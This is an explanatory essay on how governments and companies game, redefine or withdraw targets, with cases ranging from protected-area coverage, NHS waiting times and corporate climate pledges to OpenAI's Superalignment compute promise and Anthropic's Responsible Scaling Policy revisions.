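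Coverage is by far the easiest part to measure. A government needs only the legal boundaries and a map, but to judge management it has to send people to count animals, check for illegal logging and interview the rangers. The draft global report compared national targets with the global text and found that many governments had also left the other requirements out of their plans.

| Requirement in Target 3 | Countries whose national targets address it to some extent |
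|---|---|
| At least 30% of land | 78% |
| Effective management | 57% |
| Connectivity | 46% |
| Representativeness | 40% |
| Equitable governance | 37% |

The share of the planet in protected and conserved areas has grown steadily, from 17.6% of land and 8.4% of the sea in 2024 (Outlook Business, *UN Biodiversity Reports Warn of Declining Species as Conservation Efforts Struggle*) to about 20% of land and 10% of the sea by September 2026 (Campaign for Nature, *30x30 Global Assessment 2026*, 2026).

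Even coverage can be measured in different ways. The draft global report puts marine coverage above 20%, twice the campaigners' figure, because it counts only the waters that countries control and leaves out the high seas, where coverage is 1.5%. The draft explains this, but a minister may quote the higher figure without the explanation.

Other measures look much worse. Campaign for Nature reports that fewer than 7% of protected and conserved areas have a reported assessment of how well their management works. Only 13% of grasslands are inside such areas, and only 14% of threatened species have enough protected habitat. One likely reason is that governments prefer to protect land nobody else wants. In *High and Far* (2009), Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found that protected areas tend to lie on higher, steeper ground, far from roads and cities. A square kilometre of such land adds as much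 to coverage as a square kilometre of lowland meadow that farmers would fight to keep.

Legal protection also does not always prevent habitat loss. A study of more than 160,000 protected areas on land, cited by the campaign, found that 73% of them lost habitat between 2003 and 2019. The total loss was about 1.14 million square kilometres, roughly 5% of all protected land. Areas with the strictest rules lost less, which suggests that enforcement helps, though these areas are often so remote that they might have lost little anyway.

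### Conserved areas outside reserves

Since 2010 the biodiversity targets have allowed governments to count some land and sea outside formal reserves. The treaty calls these places *other effective area-based conservation measures*. Governments did not agree on a definition until 2018, two years before the Aichi deadline. To qualify, a place must meet four conditions:

- It is not already a protected area.
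- It has clear boundaries, and someone with recognised authority over it manages it.
- That management conserves its biodiversity effectively and for the long term, whatever its purpose.
- It also maintains the natural processes that go with that biodiversity, such as the supply of clean water, and respects local cultural and economic values.

A national park qualifies as a protected area because a government has dedicated it to conservation. A military training ground has a different purpose, but it can count if keeping people out has preserved its heathland. In principle, this second test is stricter because it requires results rather than an aim. Villages can also get credit under it for forests they have looked after for generations without any official recognition.

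Governments may apply the test loosely, because they assess most of these places themselves and each one they accept raises their coverage. Accepting a state forest where logging continues can immediately add thousands of square kilometres to the total. So far, undercounting is also common. Many governments told the reviewers that they had no legal framework for recognising such places, so well-conserved community land doesn't count.

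### Coverage of 30% with 7% effectively managed

An imaginary country has 100,000 square kilometres of land. In 2020 its reserves cover 17,000 of them, but it has enough rangers and money to manage only 6,000 effectively. Over the next ten years it declares 9,000 square kilometres of new reserves in the mountains and hires nobody to look after them. It also recognises 4,000 square kilometres of forest outside the reserves, and villagers manage 1,000 of those well.

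| | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reserves | 17,000 km² | 26,000 km² |
| Other conserved areas | 0 | 4,000 km² |
| **Coverage** | **17%** | **30%** |
| Effectively managed area | 6,000 km² | 7,000 km² |
| **Effectively managed share of the country** | **6%** | **7%** |
| Effectively managed share of the covered area | 35% | 23% |

The government can announce that it has reached 30%, yet it is less than a quarter of the way to what Target 3 asks for. If C is coverage and q is the share of the covered area that is effectively managed, the quantity that matters is

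E = C × q

A government can raise C without raising E if q falls enough. Outsiders cannot work out E from C alone, and most of the world's protected areas have no published assessments from which to determine q.

Even the one-point gain in the table may not be real. If the villagers were already managing their forest well in 2020, the country had 7,000 effectively managed square kilometres then too, and has gained none since. The re-scoring test detects this because it adds the forest to the figures for both years.

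The new mountain reserves still have some value, because a legal boundary can stop a mine or a road even before rangers are in place, and it gives a later government something to enforce. A few governments acknowledged in their reports to the CBD that they might formally reach 30% without the staff and management plans to make the protection meaningful.

### How English hospitals met their targets

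A measure can also lose its meaning because people change their behaviour to improve it. From 2001, the government gave every hospital and ambulance trust in England, the local bodies that run these services, a public rating of zero to three stars, based largely on a few key targets. Chief executives whose trusts got no stars risked losing their jobs. In *What's measured is what matters*, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) argued that such a system assumes that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole, and that gaming does not matter.

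The reported results were impressive. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, and by 2004 only 5.3% did. But the two researchers also assembled evidence of several kinds of gaming:

- Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some of their response times to bring them under eight minutes.
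- The services also decided which calls were life-threatening. The share they put in that category ranged from under 10% in some places to over 50% in others.
- Auditors found that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records.
- An eye hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

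Before the government tied star ratings to it, an eight-minute response was a reasonable sign of a good ambulance service, since nobody had much reason to alter the figure. Afterwards, a service could improve its figures by reaching patients faster, reclassifying calls or editing the records, and readers could not tell from the published percentage which it had done. The eye hospital moved care from patients whose waits did not count to patients whose waits did, without falsifying anything. A government can similarly meet a coverage target by spreading its existing rangers over more land.

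The gaming evidence does not prove that the improvements were false, because it shows that some trusts cheated but not how much of the total improvement came from cheating. Bevan (2009) argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that targets had brought real improvements in care. According to the LSE, where Bevan worked, hospital waiting times had fallen in England by 2002 but risen in Wales, which did not use the same system.

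The ambulance target also shows how to replace a bad measure with a better one. Under the old rules, a service could stop the clock by sending a paramedic on a motorcycle to a patient who needed transport to hospital. There was no target for patients with less urgent problems, who sometimes waited several hours. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes how a review team consulted staff and patients' groups, then cut the limit for life-threatening calls to seven minutes and stopped the clock only when the right vehicle arrived. The new measure was closer to what patients needed and harder to meet by just sending the nearest vehicle.

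### Outcomes that respond too slowly

Defenders of activity measures reply that some outcomes change too slowly to guide decisions. The Red List, the main international register of threatened species, moves a species to a safer category only after it has spent five years outside the criteria for its present one. If conservationists start work on a threatened frog in 2023 and its population recovers by 2026, the Red List cannot record the improvement before 2031, a year after the Kunming-Montreal deadline. It records deteriorations without that delay, so a short programme can look worse than it is.

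Outcome measures can also understate what an institution has achieved. Friederike Bolam and colleagues, in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021), estimated that without conservation, about three to four times as many bird and mammal species would have died out since 1993. Governments' work had made a large difference, even though they missed their target of preventing extinctions.

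This reply justifies activity measures only where someone has shown that the activity usually works. For conservation in general, the evidence is encouraging. Penny Langhammer and colleagues combined 665 trials in *The positive impact of conservation action* (2024) and found that the action improved the state of biodiversity or at least slowed its decline in about two thirds of them. In the other third, a government could have reported an activity that did no measurable good. An institution that relies on activity measures for now should therefore say in advance when it expects the outcome to respond, so that outsiders know when to stop accepting the activity as evidence.

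The slowness of extinction does not excuse the focus on coverage, however, because governments have better early signs of whether their protected areas work than the size of those areas. Satellites can detect the clearing of a protected forest within weeks, and inspectors can find out in a single visit whether a reserve has any rangers.

### Adding transition measures to corporate emissions targets

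One proposal applies these distinctions to companies' climate targets. More than half of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies have pledged to reach net-zero emissions, but the NewClimate Institute, a climate research organisation, found that their 2030 targets often don't change how the companies do business. Part of the problem is how companies count *scope 3* emissions, those of their suppliers and customers.

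Many companies estimate the emissions from goods they buy by multiplying what they spend by a standard factor, so they can report a cut only by spending less. Suppose a clothing company spends £10 million a year on fabric and the factor is 0.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide per pound spent. It reports 5,000 tonnes. If it then pays £11 million for the same amount of fabric from a mill that runs on renewable electricity, its reported emissions rise to 5,500 tonnes, although its real emissions may have halved.

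The institute proposes that companies add *transition-specific alignment targets*, which directly measure the changes an industry has to make. A carmaker would set a target for the share of zero-emission vehicles in its sales, and a clothing company would set one for electrifying its suppliers' factories. The institute found that in the car, technology, fashion and food industries, five or fewer such indicators could often cover most of a company's scope 3 emissions.

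A share of electric sales is a better measure of a carmaker's strategy than an emissions total full of estimates and purchased carbon credits. It is also fairer to newcomers, because a company that makes only electric cars will emit more as it grows, even if it is displacing dirtier rivals. But the share can go wrong in the same way as protected-area coverage. Suppose a carmaker goes from selling a million cars a year, 20% of them electric, to selling two million a few years later, 40% of them electric. Its electric share has doubled, but its annual sales of petrol cars have risen from 800,000 to 1.2 million.

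The institute proposes these targets as a complement to emissions targets, not a replacement. With both measures, an outsider can see that the carmaker is changing its products and that its emissions are still growing. If the company stopped publishing its emissions once it had the more flattering measure, the outsider would see only that its products were changing.

Companies could still game the transition measures, because "near-zero-emission steel" and even "renewable energy" have no single agreed meaning. A clothing company that buys certificates for renewable electricity while its suppliers burn coal could claim to have met its target, unless the definition requires the factories themselves to change. The institute also warns that data may be hard to get and that a standard set of indicators may not fit companies working in several industries.

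## Quiet abandonment and open withdrawal

An institution that replaces one measure with another still publishes a number that outsiders can question. If it quietly abandons a target, they may not notice, but if it withdraws the target openly, they can at least dispute its reasons.

### How to find a target that nobody mentions

A researcher can't search for a missing statement directly, so the search has to start from the original promises:

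1. Choose a year and list every target due in it, using the documents in which institutions set those targets. A list compiled from current reports would omit the very targets that institutions have dropped.
2. Wait until the results would normally appear. Companies usually publish one year's emissions during the next, so a result for 2025 is not overdue until late 2026.
3. Search later reports, press releases and web pages for each outcome.
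4. Sort the targets into four groups: met, missed, replaced by a different target, and unreported.
5. Look for independent data on the replaced and unreported targets, such as a regulator's register of emissions.

The search has to cover the target's quantity and date as well as its name. ECGI's *Staying under the radar* found that American companies appear to be changing the language they use about sustainability faster than the topics they disclose. Someone who searches only for "net zero" will therefore count some renamed targets as abandoned. A thorough search that finds nothing still does not prove that a company stopped trying, because it may have merged with another company or kept cutting its emissions without publishing the results.

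In a hypothetical industry, 50 companies each promised to cut emissions 30% by 2025. A researcher sorts the outcomes, then checks them against the regulator's register.

| Outcome in the companies' own reports | Companies | Reached the original target, according to the register |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 24 | 24 |
| Missed | 6 | 0 |
| Replaced | 8 | 2 |
| Unreported | 12 | 4 |
| **Total** | **50** | **30** |

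A journalist who counts only reported results will find 24 successes out of 30, or 80%. The true rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Without the register, the researcher could say only that the rate is between 48% (if all 20 companies with replaced or unreported targets failed) and 88% (if they all succeeded).

The size of the error depends on how much more often successful companies report their results:

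reported odds of success = true odds × (share of successes reported ÷ share of failures reported)

Here the true odds of success are 30 to 20, or 1.5. Successful companies reported 24 of their 30 results (0.8), and unsuccessful ones reported 6 of their 20 (0.3). Multiplying 1.5 by the ratio of these reporting rates (0.8 ÷ 0.3) gives odds of 4 to 1, which is the journalist's 80%. If both groups were equally likely to report, the missing results would make the estimate less certain but not inflate it. Managers readily turn to flattering measures, so equal reporting is unlikely.

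### Corporate climate targets in 2025 and 2026

Many companies set their first climate targets for 2025, and BSR, a sustainability consultancy, describes 2026 as the end of the first full cycle of corporate commitments. A researcher could now apply the method above to those targets. The best-known counts instead measure how many companies currently have a target.

Those counts are rising. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) covered 1,987 large listed companies and found that 63% had a net-zero target in September 2025, up from the previous year. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks whether companies' targets are consistent with climate science. According to its *TrendTracker* (2026), the number of companies with SBTi-validated targets grew from 2,936 to 4,299 during 2025.

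These figures are good evidence against a general collapse in target-setting, but they can't show how many companies gave up. If 100 companies drop their targets and 130 others adopt one, the total rises by 30. The total can also stay steady while targets get weaker. Net Zero Tracker found that the number of climate targets among the world's 30 largest food and agriculture companies remained stable in 2025, while companies dropped or delayed short-term targets and adopted more long-term ones. A company that replaces a 2030 target with a 2050 one still counts as having a target, but nobody can say it has missed that target until 2050.

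Evidence of disappearing targets is less systematic. Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large emitters to cut their emissions, describes "a handful" of American companies that had revised or removed targets, but does not give an exact number (*What GHG Target Regressions in the U.S. Mean for Investors*, 2026). In many of these cases, the company left the target out of its latest disclosures without a clear explanation.

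Some companies have stopped publishing the reports where a researcher would look for progress on their targets. Among the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 index, the share publishing a sustainability report fell by 6.8 percentage points in 2025, or about 34 companies, according to the *2026 State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure Report* (2026). It was the first fall in four years of tracking. A company that stops reporting may still be pursuing its targets, but outsiders can no longer use its reports to follow its progress.

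*Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) gives six examples of changes that companies disclosed where few people would notice them. Helen Tatlow manages the data at Net Zero Tracker, which keeps a record of each company's past targets.

| Company | What changed | Where the company disclosed it | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Dropped a 45% cut in carbon intensity by 2035, and lowered its 2030 target from 20% to 15–20% | Small print on page 49 of a report | Withdrawal and redefinition |
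| Tractor Supply | Dropped all its climate targets | Last item in a list of five | Withdrawal |
| UBS | Moved a target from 2025 to 2035 | Page 44 of a report | Deadline extension |
| Wells Fargo | Dropped targets for its scope 3 emissions | A dropdown menu on its website | Withdrawal |
| HSBC | Moved net zero for its operations, travel and suppliers from 2030 to 2050, with a 40% cut by 2030 | A web page | Deadline extension |
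| Volvo | Lowered its 2030 target from 75% to 65–75% | A press release | Redefinition |

None of the six companies was completely silent. Shell printed its old targets for comparison on page 49. The other companies mostly chose neutral words, such as "replaced", "revisited" or "adjustment". These disclosures fall between quiet abandonment and open withdrawal. One way to place them is to ask whether a person who heard the original promise would probably hear about the change. Tatlow similarly proposes that companies should give a change the same visibility as the original announcement.

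Tatlow chose the examples to illustrate tactics, so they do not show which kinds of company retreat most often. The Blavatnik School of Government quotes John Lang, who leads the tracker, as saying in 2025 that backtracking was "confined to fossil fuels and their financiers". The examples count against his claim, because they include a chain of farm-supply shops and a carmaker as well as an oil company and three banks.

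An outside register can reveal a lapsed commitment that a company would not announce itself. SBTi used to list companies that had promised to submit a climate target for validation within two years. In 2024 it marked many of the overdue promises "commitment removed". Stone reported in *'Commitment removed'* that the change affected more than 200 companies, including Microsoft and Unilever. The label shows that a company did not complete SBTi's process, but the company may have kept its own climate targets, as Microsoft and Unilever did.

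### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Registers of this kind depend on promises that someone can check, but a promise that OpenAI made in July 2023 turned out to be very hard to check. The company announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by then to this problem over four years. *Compute* is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, and researchers need a lot of it to experiment on large ones. OpenAI also hoped to solve the core technical problems by July 2027.

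The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received close to 20%. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it got its compute from an ordinary quarterly budget and that senior managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One said that the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

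Kahn's sources were anonymous, but people who gave their names supported the main point. Leike wrote after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". William Saunders, a former member of the team, testified to a Senate committee that its leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (Saunders, 2024). He added that the pressure to put rapid development first affected the whole industry. Five of Kahn's sources said that the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but another said that it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

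It is less clear that OpenAI broke its promise than that it gave the team too little compute. One of the sources said the company never told the team how it would spread the 20% over four years. At an even 5% a year, the team should have received a little over 4% of the July 2023 total by the time it closed ten months later. If OpenAI had planned to supply most of the compute in the final year, the team might have been due only 1% or 2%. Receiving much less than 20% therefore does not show that OpenAI broke its promise. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because a company that meant to spend so much on the problem would have had little reason to refuse them.

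In the summer of 2024, a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. They asked the company to describe its steps towards 20% or, if it would not reach that figure, to state the actual percentage (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). Altman repeated it in a post the next day (reproduced in NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, 2024). Neither gave a figure for the compute supplied so far, and their wording differed from the original.

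| Part of the promise | July 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% of the compute secured by that date | At least 20% of the resources OpenAI "had secured" (Kwon), or of "the computing resources" (Altman) |
| Purpose | Aligning superintelligent AI | Safety work across the whole company |
| Period | Four years | Several years |

OpenAI's claim that the compute was never meant for a single team has some support in the 2023 announcement, which called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. However, the announcement also described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. If those efforts now count towards the 20%, OpenAI has redefined the promise by widening its scope without raising the percentage, and can fulfil it partly with work it was already doing.

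The amount is also smaller than it sounds, because the original promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute has grown tenfold since then, 20% of the old total is 2% of the new one. Kwon's letter included that limit but Altman's post didn't, so a reader of the post could easily think OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute.

OpenAI has therefore neither openly withdrawn the promise nor given outsiders the means to check it. The promise belongs on a researcher's list of targets due in 2027. To report a result, OpenAI would have to state how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that compute, or its equivalent, it had used for aligning superintelligent AI. If it made only a general statement about spending on safety, the target would still count as unreported.

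### Scotland's 2030 emissions target

The Scottish government could not quietly abandon its target in the same way, because the target was in law and ministers had to report on it every year. In 2019 the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that advises governments in the United Kingdom, recommended that Scotland cut its emissions to 70% below their 1990 level by 2030. Among the opposition parties, Labour proposed 75% and the Greens proposed 80%. The government agreed to 75% during the final debate on the law. *Climate Change (Emissions Reduction Targets)(Scotland) Bill*, a parliamentary briefing by Kerr, describes this history.

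The law also set a target for every year, on a straight line from the 2020 target to the 2030 target. By June 2024 Scotland had missed nine of its 13 annual targets. For 2022, the last of the 13, the target was a cut of 53.8% and the actual cut was 50%. Scotland met its target for 2020, but emissions fell by 12% that year largely because of the pandemic.

In March 2024 the Climate Change Committee said in *Scotland's 2030 climate goals are no longer credible* (2024) that it no longer believed the Scottish Government would meet its target of cutting emissions by 75% by 2030. To meet it, emissions outside electricity supply, aviation and shipping would have had to fall nine times as fast between 2021 and 2030 as they had over the previous nine years. That was nearly double the rate in the committee's ambitious pathway for Scotland. The government had also postponed the draft of its next climate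 plan, due in November 2023.

Màiri McAllan, the minister responsible for net zero, accepted the finding in parliament on 18 April. Her statement, published by the Scottish government as *Climate Change Committee Scotland report* (McAllan, 2024), opened with the government's achievements and a long list of new measures, including about 24,000 more charging points for electric vehicles. She told members near the end that the 2030 target was "out of reach". She blamed cuts to Scotland's budget and "backtracking" by the British government, and called the necessary changes to the law "very minor". This was an open withdrawal because she named the target and gave reasons, but she did not make it easy to see how much was changing.

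The new law passed in November 2024. It kept the goal of net zero by 2045 but replaced the annual, 2030 and 2040 targets with *carbon budgets*, which limit total emissions over a period of usually five years (Scottish Government, *Explanatory Notes Climate Change (Emissions Reduction Targets) (Scotland) Act 2024*, 2024). Ministers later set the budgets at the levels the Climate Change Committee recommended. The budgets require average emissions to be 57% below the 1990 level for 2026–2030, rising to 94% below for 2041–2045 (Holyrood, *Scottish Government sets new carbon budgets*).

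The re-scoring test shows how far the standard fell. Under the old straight line, Scotland's emissions from 2026 to 2030 would have had to average about 70% below their 1990 level, or about 30% of that level. Scotland is now allowed to emit an average of 43%, which is roughly 40% more greenhouse gas, leaving aside any later changes in how statisticians count emissions.

Scottish voters will also have to wait longer to learn whether the government met its target. The government published its figures for 2022 in June 2024, so the result of the first carbon budget will probably arrive in 2032, a year after the election due in 2031. The Climate Change Committee reasonably preferred five-year periods because a mild winter can decide whether a country meets an annual target. Ministers must still publish emissions every year, so anyone can compare the running total with the budget.

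### What the withdrawal achieved

The committee gave the government credit for admitting it could not meet the target, but was uneasy about the precedent. Its representatives told a parliamentary committee that Scotland was the first part of the United Kingdom to withdraw a target under climate legislation. They worried that Scotland could be left with "empty-vessel legislation", a law with nothing binding in it.

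They also argued that the target itself had delayed action, because ministers could not lawfully publish a climate plan that fell short of 75% and no believable plan could reach it, so they published none. In 2023, the government had instead said that changes to British climate policy forced it to postpone the plan. The committee's chief executive was not convinced that those changes required a delay. If the committee's account is right, withdrawing the impossible target earlier would have given Scotland a usable plan sooner.

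A draft plan did follow. In February 2026 the Climate Change Committee judged that Scotland had credible plans, or plans with only some risks, for 91% of the cuts required by the first budget (*Scotland's plan means immediate climate targets are now within reach, says CCC*, 2026). Much of that improvement must come from the lower standard, but some reflects real work, since the area of peatland restored each year had almost doubled in two years, to 14,900 hectares. The share of cuts backed by such plans drops to 64% for 2031–2035 and 58% for the five years after that, according to Oxfam Scotland's *Climate progress recognised but Ministers must not bank on fanciful future fixes* (2026), which accuses ministers of gambling on technologies that remove carbon from the air.

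### Whether openness costs more than silence

The announcement did the Scottish government serious political damage within days. The BBC (2024) reported that the Scottish Conservatives called it an "absolute humiliation", while Labour said that Scotland had become "a world leader in scrapping targets". The governing Scottish National Party depended on a power-sharing agreement with the Greens, many of whom were furious. A week later the First Minister, Humza Yousaf, ended the agreement. The Greens turned against him, and on 29 April, 11 days after the withdrawal, he announced his resignation.

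Openness was at most one of several reasons for Yousaf's fall. Holyrood's *Bute House Agreement between SNP and Greens scrapped* (2024) attributes the strain on the agreement both to the climate decision and to a dispute over a review of gender services for young people. Yousaf also chose to end the deal himself. In his resignation speech, *First Minister to resign* (2024), he defended that choice and said he had hoped to keep working with the Greens less formally.

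Other institutions have suffered less for staying silent, as far as outsiders can tell. The investors quoted by Climate Action 100+ promised closer scrutiny of companies that remove targets, and one said it could not ignore such a signal when deciding where to invest. But they named no company and described no penalty they had already imposed. OpenAI received some bad publicity and questions from senators, who got little more than a restatement of the promise.

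These cases fit the idea that institutions are punished more for openly withdrawing a target than for quietly abandoning it, but they are a poor test of it. Scotland had opposition parties, a statutory target and an independent adviser that had already declared the target beyond reach. Most companies have nothing comparable, so Scotland may have been punished more because it was watched more closely, not because it was open. The examples also leave out any company that escaped punishment because nobody noticed it had dropped its target. A fair test would compare institutions that missed similar targets by similar amounts under similar scrutiny, and it would have to start from their original promises to find the ones that stayed silent.

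Openness can even help an institution if its audience dislikes the target. After conservative activists campaigned against its climate and diversity policies, Tractor Supply announced that it was dropping its climate goals. The public announcement was part of what the activists wanted, so dropping the goals quietly would not have satisfied them.

For an institution whose audience wants the target kept, the choice comes down to a comparison. Let W be the cost of withdrawing openly, S the cost of being caught after staying silent, and p the probability of getting caught. Silence is cheaper whenever

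p × S < W

Suppose exposure harms an institution three times as much as an open announcement. An institution that cares only about harm to itself will stay silent if it thinks the chance of exposure is below one in three. Critics who attack open withdrawals more fiercely raise W, and unless they also get better at finding silent ones, they make silence more attractive. If they condemn Anthropic for openly dropping its commitment to pause, for instance, but ignore a rival that never reports on its promises, other developers will notice that silence caused less trouble.

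If withdrawal carried no penalty, institutions could announce ambitious targets, collect the praise and then drop them. Raising p would be better. Scotland's reporting law had already raised it close to 1, because the government would have had to publish another missed target almost every year. For a company, p depends largely on whether anyone kept a copy of the original promise and looked for the result when it was due.

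## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic makes its old promises easier to find than most companies do. Its website has every version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and an archive of the safety goals it has finished or dropped, so outsiders can compare each promise with the one that replaced it. In most cases, though, only Anthropic can judge whether it kept the promise.

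### If-then commitments and AI Safety Levels

Anthropic wrote the first version of the policy in September 2023 to cover dangers that no model yet posed. Nobody knew when a model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon, so the company made if-then commitments instead of setting dates.

The policy sorted models and their safeguards into *AI Safety Levels*, or ASLs, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories:

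- ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023, which could produce some dangerous information but little that a search engine could not.
- ASL-3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act on their own to a limited degree.
- ASL-4 and above were for models several generations away, and Anthropic left these levels largely undefined.

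Anthropic had to test its models every three months and whenever the effective computing power used to train them had grown fourfold. If the tests pointed to ASL-3, it had to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and block dangerous uses before release. If it could not do this in time, it had to pause. To avoid reaching a level that had no rules, Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models of the level below.

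In the post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the policy would make its own teams treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that competitors might copy it. It had also hoped evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade governments to require safeguards of everyone, including ones that one company could not manage alone.

### Revisions before the first threshold

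Anthropic had broken some of its own rules by the time it replaced the first version of the policy in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls on its policy page. The company finished a round of tests three days late and changed one test without updating the policy. Some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, the tests did not establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in computing power between the test level and the dangerous level.

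In two of the four cases, Anthropic then loosened the rule it had broken. It extended the three-month interval to six months, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. It also replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, arguing that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. These are the clearest cases in the policy's history of Anthropic missing a requirement and then relaxing it, though a delay of three days probably endangered nobody.

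Version 2.1, from 31 March 2025, ended the promise to define each level in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), capability thresholds do not come in neat levels, so the company would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months after Version 2.1, Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3. The old promise would have required tests for ASL-4 at that point.

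Anthropic had done part of that work in version 2.1, which added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the threshold for AI research in two. But in February 2026 the company still described its higher levels as "largely undefined". In its notice about version 2.1 on the policy page, Anthropic calls the updates minor and mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced, so readers had to open the changelog to learn that the company had dropped a promise.

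On 14 May 2025, eight days before the ASL-3 release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2. The standard defines which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. It had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new text excluded all insiders compromised by a state, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves.

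Anthropic argued that the change reduced safety only slightly. Its main worry about biological weapons was that many people might use an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one through a *jailbreak*, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through theft by an employee. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before announcing that it had met the standard, so outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether it would have met the old one.

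### What version 3.0 changed

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower of the two AI research thresholds. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite that omitted that threshold.

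| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards | No training or deployment, with an exception in a footnote | A promise to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Next AI research threshold | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
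| Duty at that threshold | An "affirmative case" showing how Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Work on listed safety goals, with a "strong argument" for safety recommended to the industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

The most controversial change was to Anthropic's promise to hold back dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 has no such sentence. Anthropic now promises to delay if it clearly leads in building a highly capable model, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. In other cases, it can pause but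 has not promised to.

People call the old pause "implied" partly because it always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the exception through the policy's versions. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted its own competitor clause in 2025.

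The rewrite weakened the safeguards Anthropic promises by default, but they still depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors did not keep up. It now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards it already had, so the rewrite mainly weakened its future obligations.

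The additions concern disclosure. In a *Risk Report*, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists dated safety goals. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but promises to grade its progress on them publicly.

### Anthropic's argument, premise by premise

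Anthropic's case for the rewrite has four premises:

1. Capability thresholds are ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that a stronger model is available by the time they end.
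2. Governments have acted slowly. American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and ambiguous evidence did little to change it.
3. One company cannot achieve the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND grades security against the theft of model weights in five levels. It considers the highest, SL5, "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will take help from national security agencies.
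4. A company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

If all four are true, the old policy would eventually have forced Anthropic to stop without making anyone safer. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

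The first premise is a better explanation of why the thresholds failed to persuade governments than of why Anthropic should be released from its own promise. The company already had a rule of thumb for ambiguous cases, which was to apply the stricter safeguards whenever it could not rule out that a model needed them, as it did with ASL-3 in May 2025.

The second premise, that government was moving slowly, was a fair description of early 2026, but that can change. Anthropic's chief executive notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a White House accord has since recommended embedded evaluators across the industry. If slow government was a reason to withdraw the promise, Anthropic would have reason to reconsider when government moves faster, but nothing in the policy obliges it to.

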